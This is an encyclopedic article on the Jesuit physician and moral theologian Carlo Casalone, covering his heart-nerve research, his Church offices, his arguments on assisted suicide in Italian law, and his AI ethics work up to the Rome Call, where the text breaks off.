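# Carlo Casalone SJ: Career, Bioethics and Work on AI Ethics

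## From cardiology research to the Pontifical Academy for Life

Carlo Casalone SJ (born 1956) is an Italian physician, Catholic priest and moral theologian. He led the Jesuits of Italy from 2008 to 2014. In 2017 he joined the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies ethical questions about human life. He writes mainly about illness and the end of life, and since about 2020 he has also written about artificial intelligence.

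Casalone earned a medical degree and did research on the nerves of the heart before he became a Jesuit and took up moral theology. The letters SJ after his name stand for the Society of Jesus, the Jesuits' formal name, a Catholic religious order that Ignatius of Loyola founded in 1540. Moral theology, also called theological ethics, is the study of right action in the light of Christian faith.

### Medicine and the nerves of the heart

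Most of the early dates come from Casalone's own account. His *Curriculum vitae* of February 2023 lists a medical degree at the University of Milan (1975–1981), with internal medicine and cardiology as the main subjects, and a post as research physician at the city's Sacco hospital in 1982.

A few years later, he was the second of six authors on two papers about the nerves that link the heart with the spinal cord and brain. Outgoing (efferent) fibres carry commands to the heart and blood vessels, and incoming (afferent) fibres carry back information about pressure and injury. Sympathetic nerves generally speed up the heart and raise blood pressure, while the vagus nerve slows the heart.

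In *Global versus regional myocardial ischaemia* (1984), Lombardi, Casalone, P. Della Bella, G. Malfatto, M. Pagani and A. Malliani studied how these nerves respond when a coronary artery closes and part of the heart muscle runs short of blood. They used 19 anaesthetised cats, after disabling the pressure sensors of the aorta and neck arteries so that the body's ordinary correction of blood pressure could not mask the response. In some tests they closed the left main coronary artery, which supplies most of the left ventricle, and in others only the far end of one of its branches.

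With the main artery closed, blood pressure and the force of the ventricle fell. Outgoing sympathetic activity rose for about 15 seconds, then dropped for about 20 more. When the group cut the vagus nerves and repeated the test, pressure fell as before, but sympathetic activity stayed high throughout. With the smaller blockage, sympathetic activity and blood pressure rose while the ventricle worked normally. With the vagus cut, the ventricle's pressure and force rose too. All these increases vanished once the group had severed a large part of the sympathetic fibres coming from the heart. Lombardi and colleagues concluded that a blocked artery triggers two opposing reflexes at once, one through the vagus and one through the sympathetic nerves, and that which one prevails depends partly on how much muscle is short of blood.

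The second paper, *Effects of propranolol on the impulse activity of cardiovascular sympathetic afferent fibers* (Lombardi, Casalone and colleagues, 1986), deals with the incoming signals. The group, which again included Malfatto and Malliani, along with T. Gnecchi Ruscone and R. Casati, recorded from 21 sensory fibres in cats, 11 from the aorta and 10 from the pulmonary veins. When they briefly blocked the aorta to raise the pressure, firing roughly tripled, from 0.52 to 1.64 impulses a second in the aortic fibres and from 0.67 to 2.08 in the others. They then gave propranolol, a beta-blocker, which blocks one class of adrenaline receptors. The resting rate did not change, but the same rise in pressure now produced only a slight increase in firing that was not statistically significant.

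The researchers also tested four of the pulmonary fibres with a mirror-image form of the drug that lacks the beta-blocking action. It did not change their firing, but the same fibres responded less after receiving the ordinary drug, so the effect came from blocking the receptors. These fibres can drive reflexes that raise blood pressure further, a positive feedback that a beta-blocker would weaken. Both papers describe nerve pathways in anaesthetised animals with several nerves cut, and neither shows how a conscious patient would respond.

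### Into the order

While finishing his medical degree, Casalone got to know Carlo Maria Martini, the Jesuit biblical scholar who was archbishop of Milan from 1979 to 2002, on walks in the mountains. An interview with Casalone in the Italian Catholic monthly Jesus (2023) mentions these walks and the two men's conversations about attention to the sick person. Casalone does not say there whether the conversations drew him towards the Jesuits.

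Casalone's curriculum vitae gives no date for his entry into the Jesuits or his ordination, and neither do the journalists who profiled him in Italy, Belgium and the United States. Jesuits usually spend two years as novices before they start philosophy, so an entry between 1982 and 1984 would fit the gap after his hospital post, but this is guesswork.

The record of Casalone's career is reliable again from 1986. He took a diploma in philosophy at the Pontifical Theological Faculty of Southern Italy in Naples, a first degree in theology in Brussels, and a licence (the Church's equivalent of a master's degree) and doctorate at the Jesuits' Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He specialised in theological ethics and bioethics, finished his studies in 1997, and published his first book, on medicine and the interpretation of illness, in 1999.

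### Editor, adviser and provincial

A year before completing his doctorate, Casalone joined *Aggiornamenti Sociali*, a Jesuit journal of social and political affairs in Milan, where he was a writer, editor and deputy director until 2008. The job involved him in Italy's public debates over bioethics. The Pontifical Gregorian University's list of his main works, *Principali pubblicazioni*, includes articles for the journal on cloning and the morning-after pill (both 2000), the Italian law on assisted reproduction (2004) and the referendum questions about that law (2005). In 2000 he also co-wrote, with eight others, a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on whether physicians should prescribe religious activities.

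Casalone also held two advisory posts while working as an editor. From 1998 to 2004 he sat on the ethics committee of the National Cancer Institute in Milan. In a 2021 biographical note, it is called the committee for clinical research, a type of body that reviews studies on patients before they begin. From 2001 to 2008 he was a consultor (an outside adviser) to the Pontifical Council for Health Care Workers, then the Vatican's office for Catholic health care.

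In early 2008 the Society of Jesus held a General Congregation, the assembly that elects its head, the superior general. As La Civiltà Cattolica's *Dove vanno i gesuiti* recounts, the delegates accepted Peter-Hans Kolvenbach's resignation and chose Adolfo Nicolás, a Spaniard who had worked in Japan and the Philippines. Casalone wrote two articles about the congregation and became provincial of Italy that same year.

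A provincial governs the order's members and its works in one territory, the province. The superior general makes these appointments, often several at once. GC36's *New Regional Superior, new Provincials*, for example, announces four. Casalone's province was large, with about five hundred Jesuits by his account in *Moraaltheoloog Carlo Casalone*, an interview with the Belgian Catholic website Otheo.

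Casalone's curriculum vitae does not mention the provincialate. The dates come from *Jesus* and from the newspaper *Avvenire*, where Rizzi (2023), in *La lezione di Martini*, also writes that he led the province for six years. For 2008–2014, Casalone lists the office of vice grand chancellor, an oversight post, at the theological faculties of Southern Italy and Sardinia. These are exactly the years of the provincialate, so the office probably came with it.

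Between 2008 and 2015 he was also the superior general's delegate for *La Civiltà Cattolica*, the Jesuit journal that the Vatican's Secretariat of State reviews before publication. Judging by the title, he acted for Nicolás in the order's dealings with the journal, but he does not describe his duties. His leadership duties seem to have left him little time to write. The Gregorian's selected list of his publications includes no article or chapter by him alone between 2008 and 2015, after a steady run of them in the decade before. His own articles in *La Civiltà Cattolica* start only in 2017.

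Casalone taught courses at the Gregorian and at the Pedro Arrupe Institute in Palermo between 1997 and 2002. From 2014 to 2017 he was an associate professor at the faculty in Naples where he had studied philosophy. He returned to the Gregorian in 2018 as a visiting professor, and he told Otheo that he teaches a course there on euthanasia and assisted suicide.

### The Martini Foundation

Jesuits in Europe's *Carlo Maria Martini* describes Martini as the liberal contender for the papacy in the 2005 conclave. He died in August 2012 and left all his writings to the Jesuits, specifically to the Italian province, which Casalone then headed. Casalone told Otheo that the province and the archdiocese of Milan decided to set up a foundation to look after them. The Fondazione Carlo Maria Martini's *Statuto* (2017) defines its purpose as honouring the cardinal's memory and promoting the study of his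 life and works. Casalone has been its president since it began in 2013, and kept the post after his term as provincial ended.

Much of the foundation's work is editorial because Martini did not write out his books, retreats and sermons. He spoke, someone recorded him, and others turned the recordings into text. The foundation therefore has a huge audio archive, from which it issues podcasts, and a collected edition still in progress. It also joined a publisher in asking Pope Francis to comment on Martini's reflections about the office of bishop, and Catholic Outlook's *His Origins and Inspirations* reports that Francis accepted with enthusiasm.

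Casalone wrote *Sapienza e profezia* ("Wisdom and prophecy", 2023) about what unifies Martini's thought. He drew on some forty notebooks in which Martini had commented over fifty years on biblical passages, films and personal meetings. He told the magazine *Jesus* that people who take up this legacy should learn to read present events as Martini had, rather than merely preserve or commemorate what he said and did.

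### At the Academy

John Paul II founded the Pontifical Academy for Life in February 1994 to uphold the worth of human life and personal dignity. Pope Francis widened its field in 2016. Catholic News Service's *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life* lists the additions: dignity at every stage of life, respect between genders and generations, and a "human ecology" that includes the rest of creation. The Academy's later interest in AI developed under this broader mandate. The Academy's work is mainly scientific. Under the current statute, which Pope Leo XIV approved on 27 February 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026), it studies questions about human life across disciplines, offers training in bioethics, and informs Church leaders, medical institutions and the public of its results. It must do this in full respect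 of the Magisterium, the Church's teaching authority.

Casalone came to the Academy at a tense time. The terms of the existing members had ended abruptly in December 2016, and in August 2017 the Academy published the names of 89 corresponding members, 28 of them new. Edward Pentin's National Catholic Register article, *Respected US Pro-Lifers Prominent Among Latest Pontifical Academy for Life Appointments*, listed Casalone among newcomers whose views on contraception worried conservative critics. Pentin's evidence about Casalone was thin. He quoted nothing Casalone had written, and pointed to Casalone's presidency of the foundation named after Martini and to Martini's opposition to *Humanae vitae*, the 1968 encyclical in which Paul VI rejected artificial contraception. Casalone declined to say whether he agreed with Martini, replying that there were "a few presuppositions that need further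 clarification" and that he needed more time.

In 2024 Casalone co-wrote *La gioia della vita* ("The joy of life"), a book on the theological ethics of life, with seven others. Pentin had questioned the appointments of four of them (Maurizio Chiodi, Anne-Marie Pelletier, Pierangelo Sequeri and Alain Thomasset) in the same article. The book is a better indication of Casalone's theological associations, but it does not establish his own view on contraception.

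Writers describe his position at the Academy in different ways, which matters when one of his texts appears to represent the Academy's view. His formal title is corresponding member. The pope names the ordinary members, up to a limit of seventy, while the Academy's governing council chooses corresponding members for five-year terms. Members attend the general assemblies, present papers and propose topics for study. The Catholic News Agency's *What is the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life* called him simply a "member" when it reported in 2022 on the protests against his article on assisted suicide, which is correct but leaves out the rest of his work there.

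Casalone also works in the Academy's central office. His curriculum vitae lists him as a corresponding member and a *collaboratore stabile* (regular collaborator) in the scientific section, the half of the office that handles study, training and information. *Human-centric AI*, a 2021 policy paper by Casalone, Floridi and colleagues, gives him a more senior title in its biographical note, "coordinator of the Scientific section". This is unlikely to be a plain mistake, because one co-author was Renzo Pegoraro, then the Academy's chancellor and second-ranking officer. But the 2026 statute provides for a coordinator only in the secretariat, the other half of the office, and Casalone did not use the title in 2023. It probably described an internal role he held around 2021. None of these titles gives him authority to speak for the Academy, which its president officially represents.

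Pegoraro, a priest who, like Casalone, trained first as a doctor, became president at the end of May 2025. On 25 March 2026 he wrote in the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Messaggio elezione a vescovo* (2026) that he was still in office when he learned of his appointment as a bishop. In April Andrea Ciucci, a priest from Milan, took over as chancellor. GCatholic's *Pontifical Academy for Life* (2026), a directory page last updated on 4 May, lists only Pegoraro and Ciucci as current officials, but it covers just the top posts, so Casalone's absence means little.

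The evidence about Casalone himself ends before late 2026. The Otheo interview, which dates from between the Academy's 2024 lexicon on end-of-life questions and November 2025, describes him as attached to the Academy and the Gregorian and still president of the Martini Foundation. He had recently been to Japan on a working visit for the Academy. In January 2026 the Gregorian's website still carried his list of publications, the latest of which was an article from 2025. He was still a member of the Academy in February 2023, more than five years after his first appointment. If a second term began in 2022, it would last until 2027, so he may well still be a member.

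## Writing on illness, treatment and assisted suicide

### Illness beyond biomedicine

Casalone's first book, *Medicina, macchine e uomini* ("Medicine, machines and people") (Casalone, 1999), came out of his doctoral thesis. It treats illness as open to several interpretations and draws on the Belgian philosopher of science Jean Ladrière for a way to make medicine more humane. The same year, Casalone wrote three articles on illness for *Aggiornamenti Sociali*. The Pontifical Gregorian University lists one of them as "Illness beyond biomedicine", a title that sums up his claim that biomedicine explains only part of illness. For example, a cardiologist can explain a blocked artery as a fault in the body and still not know what the illness means to the patient, who may have had to stop working or begun to depend on a daughter.

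Much later, Casalone drew a conclusion about the end of life in *La discussione parlamentare sul suicidio assistito*, a January 2022 article in *La Civiltà Cattolica* on an Italian assisted-suicide bill. He argued that if people expect medicine to master biological processes and satisfy everyone's wish for health, it seems reasonable to ask doctors to shorten life as a last act of control when that mastery fails. He wanted people to question the expectation instead. His argument may explain why some people ask to die, but it does not show that they are wrong to ask, since a patient with no illusions about medicine could make the same request.

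Casalone also co-wrote an article about a different way of overextending medicine, by prescribing religion. *Should Physicians Prescribe Religious Activities* (Sloan, Bagiella, VandeCreek and colleagues, 2000), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found only a weak case for doctors recommending prayer or churchgoing in addition to treatment. Casalone and most of his co-authors came from a New York chaplaincy organisation.

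Supporters of the idea said that religious people are healthier. Sloan and colleagues accepted that two good studies had linked attendance at services with lower mortality, but they found no convincing evidence for prayer or Bible reading. A link across a population also does not show that patients would go to church on a doctor's advice, or that going would make them healthier. Sloan and colleagues pointed out that doctors do not tell patients to marry, although married people also tend to be healthier. Supporters also said religion comforts the sick. Sloan and colleagues agreed that it often does, but said that advice about religion can become coercive because patients treat a doctor's advice as authoritative.

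The last argument was that patients want it. In one survey of hospital patients, 48 percent wanted their doctors to pray with them, but only 37 percent wanted doctors to discuss religion more, and 47 percent wanted no such discussion. Sloan and colleagues suggested that doctors refer patients who want spiritual support to chaplains. They also objected for the sake of religion, because using faith as one uses antibiotics suggests that its value lies in its effects on health.

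The evidence on religion and health was disputed at the time. List (2005), in *Clinical Issues and the Empirical Dimensions of the Religion and Health Connection*, quotes a 1999 statement by Harold Koenig and colleagues that it was "neither weak nor inconsistent". Both sides agreed that doctors should take account of patients' beliefs. The objection about a doctor's authority would still hold even if Koenig were right about the data.

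### Killing, letting die and proportionate treatment

Casalone has written about end-of-life decisions since at least 2002. His position starts from the distinction between killing a patient and letting a patient die. Its defenders usually argue that a doctor who gives a lethal drug causes and intends the death, while a doctor who stops a useless treatment lets the disease run its course. Casalone told Otheo that not everyone accepts the distinction, but solid arguments support it. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction carries no moral weight in itself, and that if the motive and the outcome are the same, letting someone die slowly may be crueller.

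The distinction allows Casalone to reject euthanasia without asking doctors to prolong life at any cost. In the same interview, he said that many people wrongly believe the Church wants doctors to use every available treatment. Pius XII accepted in 1957 that doctors may withhold or stop treatments that no longer serve the person's overall good. Catholic writers call this a judgement of proportionality, in which the burdens of a treatment are weighed against its likely benefit. A ventilator may be proportionate for someone recovering from pneumonia but disproportionate for someone in the last days of a lung disease. Casalone told the magazine Jesus that Cardinal Martini firmly opposed both euthanasia and excessive treatment.

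Italy already had a law that fitted this view. Under law 219 of 2017, medical staff and the patient, with the family where possible, can agree to stop treatment they judge disproportionate. People can also write advance directives and name someone to speak for them. Casalone found parts of the law ambiguous, but thought Parliament could reasonably have legislated no further. He noted in La Civiltà Cattolica that two years after the law passed, only 0.7 percent of the population had written a directive. Access to palliative care, the subject of a 2010 law, was still patchy. He would have preferred politicians to put these two laws into practice before taking up assisted suicide.

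Artificial feeding is the hardest case for this position, because many Catholics see food and water as basic care that no one may withdraw, rather than as treatment. The Academy covered the question in its *Piccolo lessico del fine-vita* ("Small lexicon of the end of life", 2024), a short book on about twenty topics, including palliative care, resuscitation and organ donation. The Gregorian lists it among Casalone's joint works, under the Academy's name. He told Otheo that it explains common terms and the Church's position on them. It also distinguishes law from ethics, since the law may allow something that is still wrong. The Academy planned separate editions because laws differ so much between countries, and an English one was proving difficult.

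Casalone says that doctors may stop artificial feeding too, and that a 2007 note from the Vatican's doctrinal office already pointed that way. This is a generous reading, because the note made feeding obligatory for patients in a vegetative state unless the body could not absorb the food or the feeding caused significant discomfort. Doctors could not stop merely because they were sure the patient would never regain consciousness. Casalone adds that the Church must reinterpret the note, since Italy had no legal rules on advance directives in 2007 and people can now refuse such treatment ahead of time. But by his own account, a change in the law cannot settle a moral question. The better argument from proportionality is that only the patient can say how heavy a burden is, and a directive lets the patient say so in advance.

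### Relational autonomy and pressure on the weak

Supporters of assisted dying also appeal to dignity, by which many mean the freedom to decide for oneself. Casalone answers with relational autonomy, the view that other people shape a person's choices and are affected by them. He gave Otheo the example of face masks in the pandemic, which protect the wearer and slow the spread of the virus.

Casalone develops the argument further in the La Civiltà Cattolica version, where he says that relationships are part of people's existence from the start, rather than something they form later as if by contract. Everyone receives life from others and learns to trust before being able to give informed consent to anything. Because people's freedom depends on others in this way, he argues, they are also answerable to others for how they use it, so a decision to die is never purely private. He grants that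 the older idea of autonomy was important in protecting people from intrusive power.

This leads to his main argument against legal euthanasia. Once the law offers an assisted death, people who are old, ill or dependent may feel that they ought to take it, because they see themselves as a burden. A seemingly free request may then be a response to social pressure, some of it economic. A law meant to widen freedom thus narrows it for the most vulnerable. Casalone calls this reasoning a form of rule consequentialism, which judges a rule by its effects on everyone who lives under it, so the case of one strong, well-informed patient who really wants to die does not refute the argument.

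His evidence comes mostly from Belgium and the Netherlands. In 2014, Belgium extended euthanasia to minors whom doctors judge capable of understanding the decision. Belgian doctors also accept as grounds for euthanasia "polypathology", a combination of lesser ailments common in old age, which in practice can cover people who are simply tired of living. Citing a 2018 collection on Belgium, Casalone adds that euthanasia and deep sedation without consent have become more common. He acknowledges the argument that precise conditions and proper checks can prevent such a slide, but says experience suggests otherwise.

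However, wider eligibility need not mean that patients are under pressure, since legislators may extend a law because they think the original reasons apply to more people. Casalone also offers no figures on patients who asked to die because they felt like a burden. The cases without consent are more troubling, but a rise after legalisation does not prove that legalisation caused it. His argument also applies to a choice he thinks the law should allow, because a patient who feels like a burden can just as well refuse a ventilator. To treat that refusal differently from a request to die, he has to rely on the distinction between killing and letting die.

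### The 2022 article and the imperfect law

News reports gave conflicting accounts of an article Casalone wrote in January 2022. Catholic News Agency described it as "supporting legalized assisted suicide". *Jesuit journal echoes church teaching on 'imperfect laws'*, a report that the journal La Civiltà Cattolica posted on its own website, presented it as a call to restrict the practice as much as possible. Both accounts have some basis in the text.

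A road accident left Fabiano Antoniani, known as DJ Fabo, blind and paralysed in all four limbs. Marco Cappato, a right-to-die campaigner, helped him to end his life and then reported himself to the authorities. In ruling 242 of 2019 the Constitutional Court kept assisting suicide as a crime under article 580 of the penal code, but exempted helpers from punishment if the person they help depends on life-sustaining treatment, has an irreversible illness that causes suffering they find intolerable, and can decide freely. The Court asked Parliament to pass a law on the subject.

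Parliament was slow to act. On 9 December 2021, two committees of the Chamber of Deputies approved a text that merged several proposals (Riccardo 2022). Meanwhile, campaigners had collected more than 1.2 million signatures for a referendum on a different crime, killing a consenting person (article 579). A yes vote would have removed the penalty, even if the victim was healthy, unless the victim was a minor, was mentally impaired or had consented under deception or force.

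Casalone went through the bill clause by clause. It let people ask for help with suicide, under conditions close to the Court's, but did not create a right to suicide. He wanted parts of it tightened. An ethics committee in the Marche region had recently decided that a paralysed man known as "Mario" met the life-support condition because of a pacemaker, a catheter and manual bowel care. Casalone suggested an amendment requiring that stopping the treatment lead to death "directly and in a short time". He approved of the rule that patients must first have access to palliative care, and of the right of staff to refuse to take part. He also wanted the bill to use the plain term "assistance in suicide", because its own term, "medically assisted voluntary death", often covers euthanasia as well.

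Casalone described assisted suicide as an evil and said outright that the bill departed from Church teaching. He asked what a member of Parliament who shares that view should do, and answered with the idea of an imperfect law, which permits something its supporter thinks wrong but prevents a worse law. Church authorities had already applied this idea to abortion. He argued that rejecting the bill might help the referendum pass, while an amended bill could help prevent that. In his view, a legislator who votes for such a law leaves citizens able to commit the wrong but does not commit it personally. He also thought that another failure to legislate would damage public trust in Parliament.

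He admitted that the principle did not apply automatically, because no more permissive law was yet in force and he was weighing risks. He therefore concluded cautiously that one should not rule out that support for the bill is compatible with the achievable common good. Casalone supported passing a law that allows assisted suicide, as a means of limiting it. An Italian press comment, *Fine vita, si incrina il muro vaticano* (2022), described a crack in the Vatican's wall, since the Secretariat of State reviews the journal, but stressed that doctrine had not changed.

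### The critics

Some 60 pro-life associations soon protested in a joint statement, according to CNE.news' *Pro-lifers disagree with Italian moral theologian on assisted suicide* (2022). National Catholic Register's *Jesuit Journal Criticized for Article Supporting Assisted Suicide Bill in Italy* dates the statement to 13 January. The associations were astonished that a journal expected to echo Church teaching would take such a position, and said that Casalone had failed to see the bill as a euthanasia law. They pointed to a clause under which a judge could still allow the death after the doctor and the committee had refused. They also thought it wrong to give in to a referendum before the Constitutional Court had decided whether to allow it.

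Members of the Academy were divided. The theologian Marie-Jo Thiel defended Casalone in a newspaper, and Pegoraro, then chancellor, appeared sympathetic in an interview with *La Croix*. Jean-Marie Le Méné, who heads the Lejeune Foundation, replied in *Le Figaro* on 14 February. He insists in the piece, translated as *La Chiesa non può approvare la legalizzazione del suicidio assistito* (Le Méné, 2022), that no one had consulted the members and that Casalone and Thiel spoke only for themselves.

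Le Méné's main objection concerns *Evangelium vitae*, John Paul II's 1995 encyclical on human life. Section 73 allows a legislator to vote for a more restrictive law to replace a more permissive one, but Le Méné says this applies only if the permissive law is already in force. In his view, Casalone was proposing to create a bad law to avoid a hypothetical worse one. Le Méné adds that nothing would stop later parliaments from extending the law, so euthanasia would arrive sooner.

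He reads the encyclical too strictly. Its wording covers a permissive law "already passed or ready to be voted on", and a referendum could fall under the second description. But the encyclical refers to a restrictive law that replaces the permissive one, which this bill could not do. The bill dealt with article 580 and the referendum with article 579, so both could have taken effect. The bill was therefore a weak barrier to the referendum. Casalone conceded that it could not legally block the referendum and would only give the referendum's opponents a political argument.

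The objection that the law could later be extended is harder for him to answer, because he himself argues that the conditions have loosened in Belgium, and the same could happen in Italy. His best reply would be that they were already loosening in Italy without a statute, as the case of "Mario" showed, and that Parliament could at least slow the process. This would also give him a firmer comparison than the referendum, because the Court's 2019 exception was in force. However, the bill was stricter than that exception in some respects and looser in others. It required a fatal prognosis where illness was the ground for the request, but it also admitted people with an "irreversible clinical condition" who were not expected to die soon.

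Other critics cited Pope Francis, who said on 9 February that people should accompany the dying without causing death or helping with any form of suicide. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Eutanasia, il Papa stoppa La Civiltà Cattolica* took this as a rejection of both the bill and the referendum, and so as a rebuke to Casalone. But Casalone also thinks assisted suicide is wrong, and Francis's words do not settle how a legislator should vote when every available outcome permits it.

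### Italian law since 2022

On 15 February 2022, a day after Le Méné's article, the Constitutional Court ruled the referendum inadmissible because it would have left human life without the minimum protection the constitution requires. The associations had been right to advise waiting. Casalone's most urgent reason for an imperfect law was gone within weeks, but his other reasons, the legal gap and the harm to Parliament's credibility, remained.

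The Chamber passed the bill in March 2022, but the Senate had not voted on it when an early election ended the legislature that autumn. A new bill under the name of Alfredo Bazoli, one of the two deputies who had steered the earlier bill, reached the Senate floor in June 2026. The centre-right majority sent it back to committee, according to QdS's *Fine vita, maggioranza stoppa esame aula Senato* (2026), and the opposition leader Elly Schlein said that those who wanted no law at all had won. By late September, the two bills before the Justice and Health committees had made no progress since the summer break, according to Zazoom's *Fine vita stallo al Senato tra nodo tecnico e accuse sul rinvio* (2026).

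Italy therefore still has no national statute on assisted suicide, and the Court's 2019 exception remains the basis of the law. Killing a consenting person is still a crime. In ruling 135 of 2024, the Court accepted that catheters and manual bowel care can count as life support if the patient would foreseeably die soon without them. This requirement is close to the time limit Casalone had proposed, although he meant it to narrow the condition.

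Several regions have passed their own laws, and the national government has opposed them. Savonanews' *Fine vita, legge nella 'palude' del Senato* (2026) reported in September that the government had acted against the laws of Tuscany and Sardinia, and then Emilia-Romagna's, leaving only Veneto's unopposed. On 6 November, Modica's *Fine vita, reset delle leggi regionali* (2026) described the two Senate bills as still stalled. By then, Veneto's law was also in dispute.

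## AI, moral responsibility and the Rome Call

### Robots and algorithms reach the Academy

Casalone's work on AI at the Academy began with robots. In early January 2019 he told Catholic News Service that the Academy, which was founded to protect human life, was studying robots because their abilities were changing fast and increasingly affected people's lives, relationships and communities, and the rest of creation (Glatz, 2019, *Robots and AI*).

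Glatz's report appeared on 4 January, two days before the date on the papal letter usually treated as the start of this work. In that letter, *Humana Communitas*, Francis (2019) marked the Academy's 25th anniversary and asked it to study "emerging and converging" technologies. These are nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and the cognitive sciences, which increasingly develop together. The Academy had evidently already chosen robots as a subject, and the letter gave that subject papal backing and placed it in a wider context. Casalone's commentary on the letter appeared in English as *Humana Communitas* (2020).

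The Academy devoted its annual meeting of February 2019 to the ethics of robots. In his address to the members, *Robo Ethics* (2019), Francis warned that the name "artificial intelligence" could mislead, because devices that simulate human abilities lack human qualities. The next meeting, on 26–28 February 2020, was about AI in ethics, law and health. Arocho Esteves reports in *Humanity, ethics must be at center of AI technology, pope says* that Francis's message to the meeting called for ethical standards that put humanity and the common good first.

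According to his curriculum vitae, Casalone also sat from 2019 to 2021 on the jury of Cicerone, an Italian consensus conference on rehabilitation with robots and electromechanical devices for people with neurological disabilities. At a consensus conference, working groups usually review the evidence and a jury turns it into recommendations. He does not say what he contributed. In 2022 he joined the scientific committee of the Don Gnocchi foundation, which runs rehabilitation centres.

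### Why technology is not neutral

Casalone's fullest statement on AI under his own name is a 2020 article in La Civiltà Cattolica about the February meeting. Much of the article comments on Pope Francis's message, and some of its most striking lines are Francis's words, which Casalone quotes with approval.

Casalone starts with Cambridge Analytica, the political advertising firm that used data from millions of Facebook profiles. He writes that it influenced the American presidential election of 2017 and the Brexit referendum of 2018. Both votes took place in 2016, and the influence is doubtful. In October 2020 Britain's data protection regulator reported that the firm had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. His sounder example is the phone apps that China and South Korea used to trace people's movements and meetings during the Covid-19 epidemic. He argues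 that the emergency justified the apps but also made people more willing to accept very close surveillance.

He concludes from these cases that nobody should treat digital technology as good in itself, or even as neutral. He also argues that digital systems have spread so widely that people no longer notice them, and that they shape habits of thought and ways of relating to others. His argument therefore doesn't rest only on the two cases, which could be read as people misusing a neutral tool. He borrows the word "onlife" from a group of thinkers around the philosopher Luciano Floridi to describe a life in which it no longer makes sense to ask whether someone is online or offline.

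Memory is his best example. People remember some things and forget others, while machines keep whatever people store in them until someone deletes it. A society's knowledge of its past then depends less on what survives over the centuries and more on what someone has digitised. This happens even when nobody misuses the technology, so memory supports his claim better than Cambridge Analytica does.

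### Unequal knowledge and scattered responsibility

The next argument is that personal data gives companies power over people. People leave traces online, mostly without knowing it, and companies collect these in huge databases. Algorithms then predict what those people will do and feel, and can steer their decisions. Casalone quotes Francis's complaint that a few people know everything about us while we know nothing about them. Francis thought this imbalance weakens critical thinking and the conscious use of freedom, concentrates wealth and knowledge, and endangers democracy.

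Casalone adds that comparing data to oil conveys how profitable data is but little else. He prefers Microsoft president Brad Smith's comparison of data to the air we breathe. Microsoft holds a great deal of such data, and Smith signed the document that Casalone goes on to recommend, but Casalone does not discuss this conflict of interest.

AI also makes it harder to say who is responsible for an action. Francis had observed that a personal act now combines a human contribution with automatic calculation, which makes it harder to understand the act, foresee its effects and assign responsibility. If a rehabilitation robot moves a patient's leg too forcefully and injures it, for example, the fault may lie with the engineer who set the limits, the company that tested the device, the hospital that bought it or the therapist who chose the programme. Casalone notes that there is barely any vocabulary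 in ethics for such cases, and that writers are trying out terms like "distributed" action and "diffuse" responsibility.

Casalone proposes following a technology from research and design through production, distribution and use, and identifying who is responsible at each stage. He bases this on systems thinking, which studies how parts interact and where an observer draws a system's boundary. A former heart researcher, he uses an example from anatomy, where assigning the blood vessels of the lungs to the circulatory or the respiratory system is a matter of choice. Similarly, someone who examines only the last step of a decision will miss the people who shaped it earlier.

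Casalone therefore thinks it is not enough to teach users to be careful or to trust researchers' consciences. He wants organisations that stand between the individual and the state to represent users' moral concerns at every stage. He does not say which ones, though patients' associations and trade unions would fit. His one example is a manifesto in which Engineers Without Borders asked engineers to take responsibility for the social effects of their work, and asked universities to teach them about those effects.

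Casalone calls this field "algorethics", a term he takes from the theologian Paolo Benanti that means the ethical development of algorithms. He compares it with the early days of bioethics, when doctors and geneticists raised moral questions about their own work, as computer scientists do now. Bioethics eventually gained ethics committees, such as those on which Casalone has served, that can stop a study before it begins. Algorethics had no comparable body in 2020, and he does not propose one.

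### Moral action and AI agents

Casalone is firmest on the difference between people and machines. He writes that moral action comes from conscious, free decisions. People have consciousness and free will, recognise both in others, and can question the criteria by which they decide. A machine's behaviour comes from programming by others, even if nobody can fully predict the result. We can judge that behaviour by the values it serves or neglects, but strictly speaking only humans have moral intentions.

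He says the same of autonomy in the moral sense, which requires self-knowledge and the ability to decide for reasons. Here he draws on a 2018 statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers and a 2019 text from the Catholic bishops of the European Union. In his view, machines calculate and select but do not think or decide.

Casalone wrote this before people commonly used AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps, use other software and revise their plans with little supervision. Testing his claim on them goes beyond what he wrote, and the result differs between the two abilities he relies on.

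As far as an observer can tell, the ability to question one's own criteria no longer separates people from machines. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to rank patients for rehabilitation places by how much their walking is likely to improve. A current agent can point out that this rule puts people with permanent disabilities last, object to it and propose another. It can criticise its own standing instructions in the same way.

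People get their first standards from parents, teachers and the culture around them, and Casalone's own case for relational autonomy starts from this dependence on others. He might reply that the agent's objections come from outside, through its training, but that would not be enough to disqualify the machine.

Casalone has a better reply in a short article he co-wrote for *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. It came out of a working group the Church had convened on the ethics of robots, with embodiment, agency and intelligence as its themes. He and his co-authors objected to "a reduction of intelligence to only behaviour", in a passage that Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, quotes in *Tecnologie digitali ed etica* (2021). They also pointed out that machines shape society and are shaped by it, which ties them to human beings. Paglia adds that AI systems have no body,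 whereas human intelligence is bound up with desire and with what people learn through their senses. On this view, an agent that criticises a rule produces the right words but has nothing at stake.

That may be true, but it makes the ability to question one's criteria depend on consciousness, so it is no longer a separate reason. Nothing agents can do weakens the appeal to consciousness and freedom, because there is no agreed test for consciousness and an agent's fluent answers cannot supply one. The lack of a test also makes it hard to prove that agents are not conscious. Philosophers disagree about freedom as well. Some think a free choice requires only the ability to respond to reasons, which a machine might one day have. Casalone states that only humans have consciousness and freedom, but the article contains little argument for this.

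The practical conclusion does not depend on Casalone's claim about what machines can never be. A hospital that lets an agent rank its patients should answer for the ranking whether or not the agent is conscious, because the agent cannot compensate anyone or lose a licence. Blaming the agent would also let the people who built and bought it escape responsibility. Casalone's stage-by-stage account of responsibility is therefore more convincing than his claim about machines.

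### The Rome Call

The 2020 meeting ended on 28 February with the presentation of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles drafted by experts from several fields. Casalone explains that the drafters used human rights as common ground because people with different religions and philosophies can agree on them without agreeing on what justifies them. Human rights also leave the detailed legal rules open.

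The Call covers three areas:

- **Ethics:** AI should respect the values behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, serve both humanity as a whole and each person, and protect the planet.
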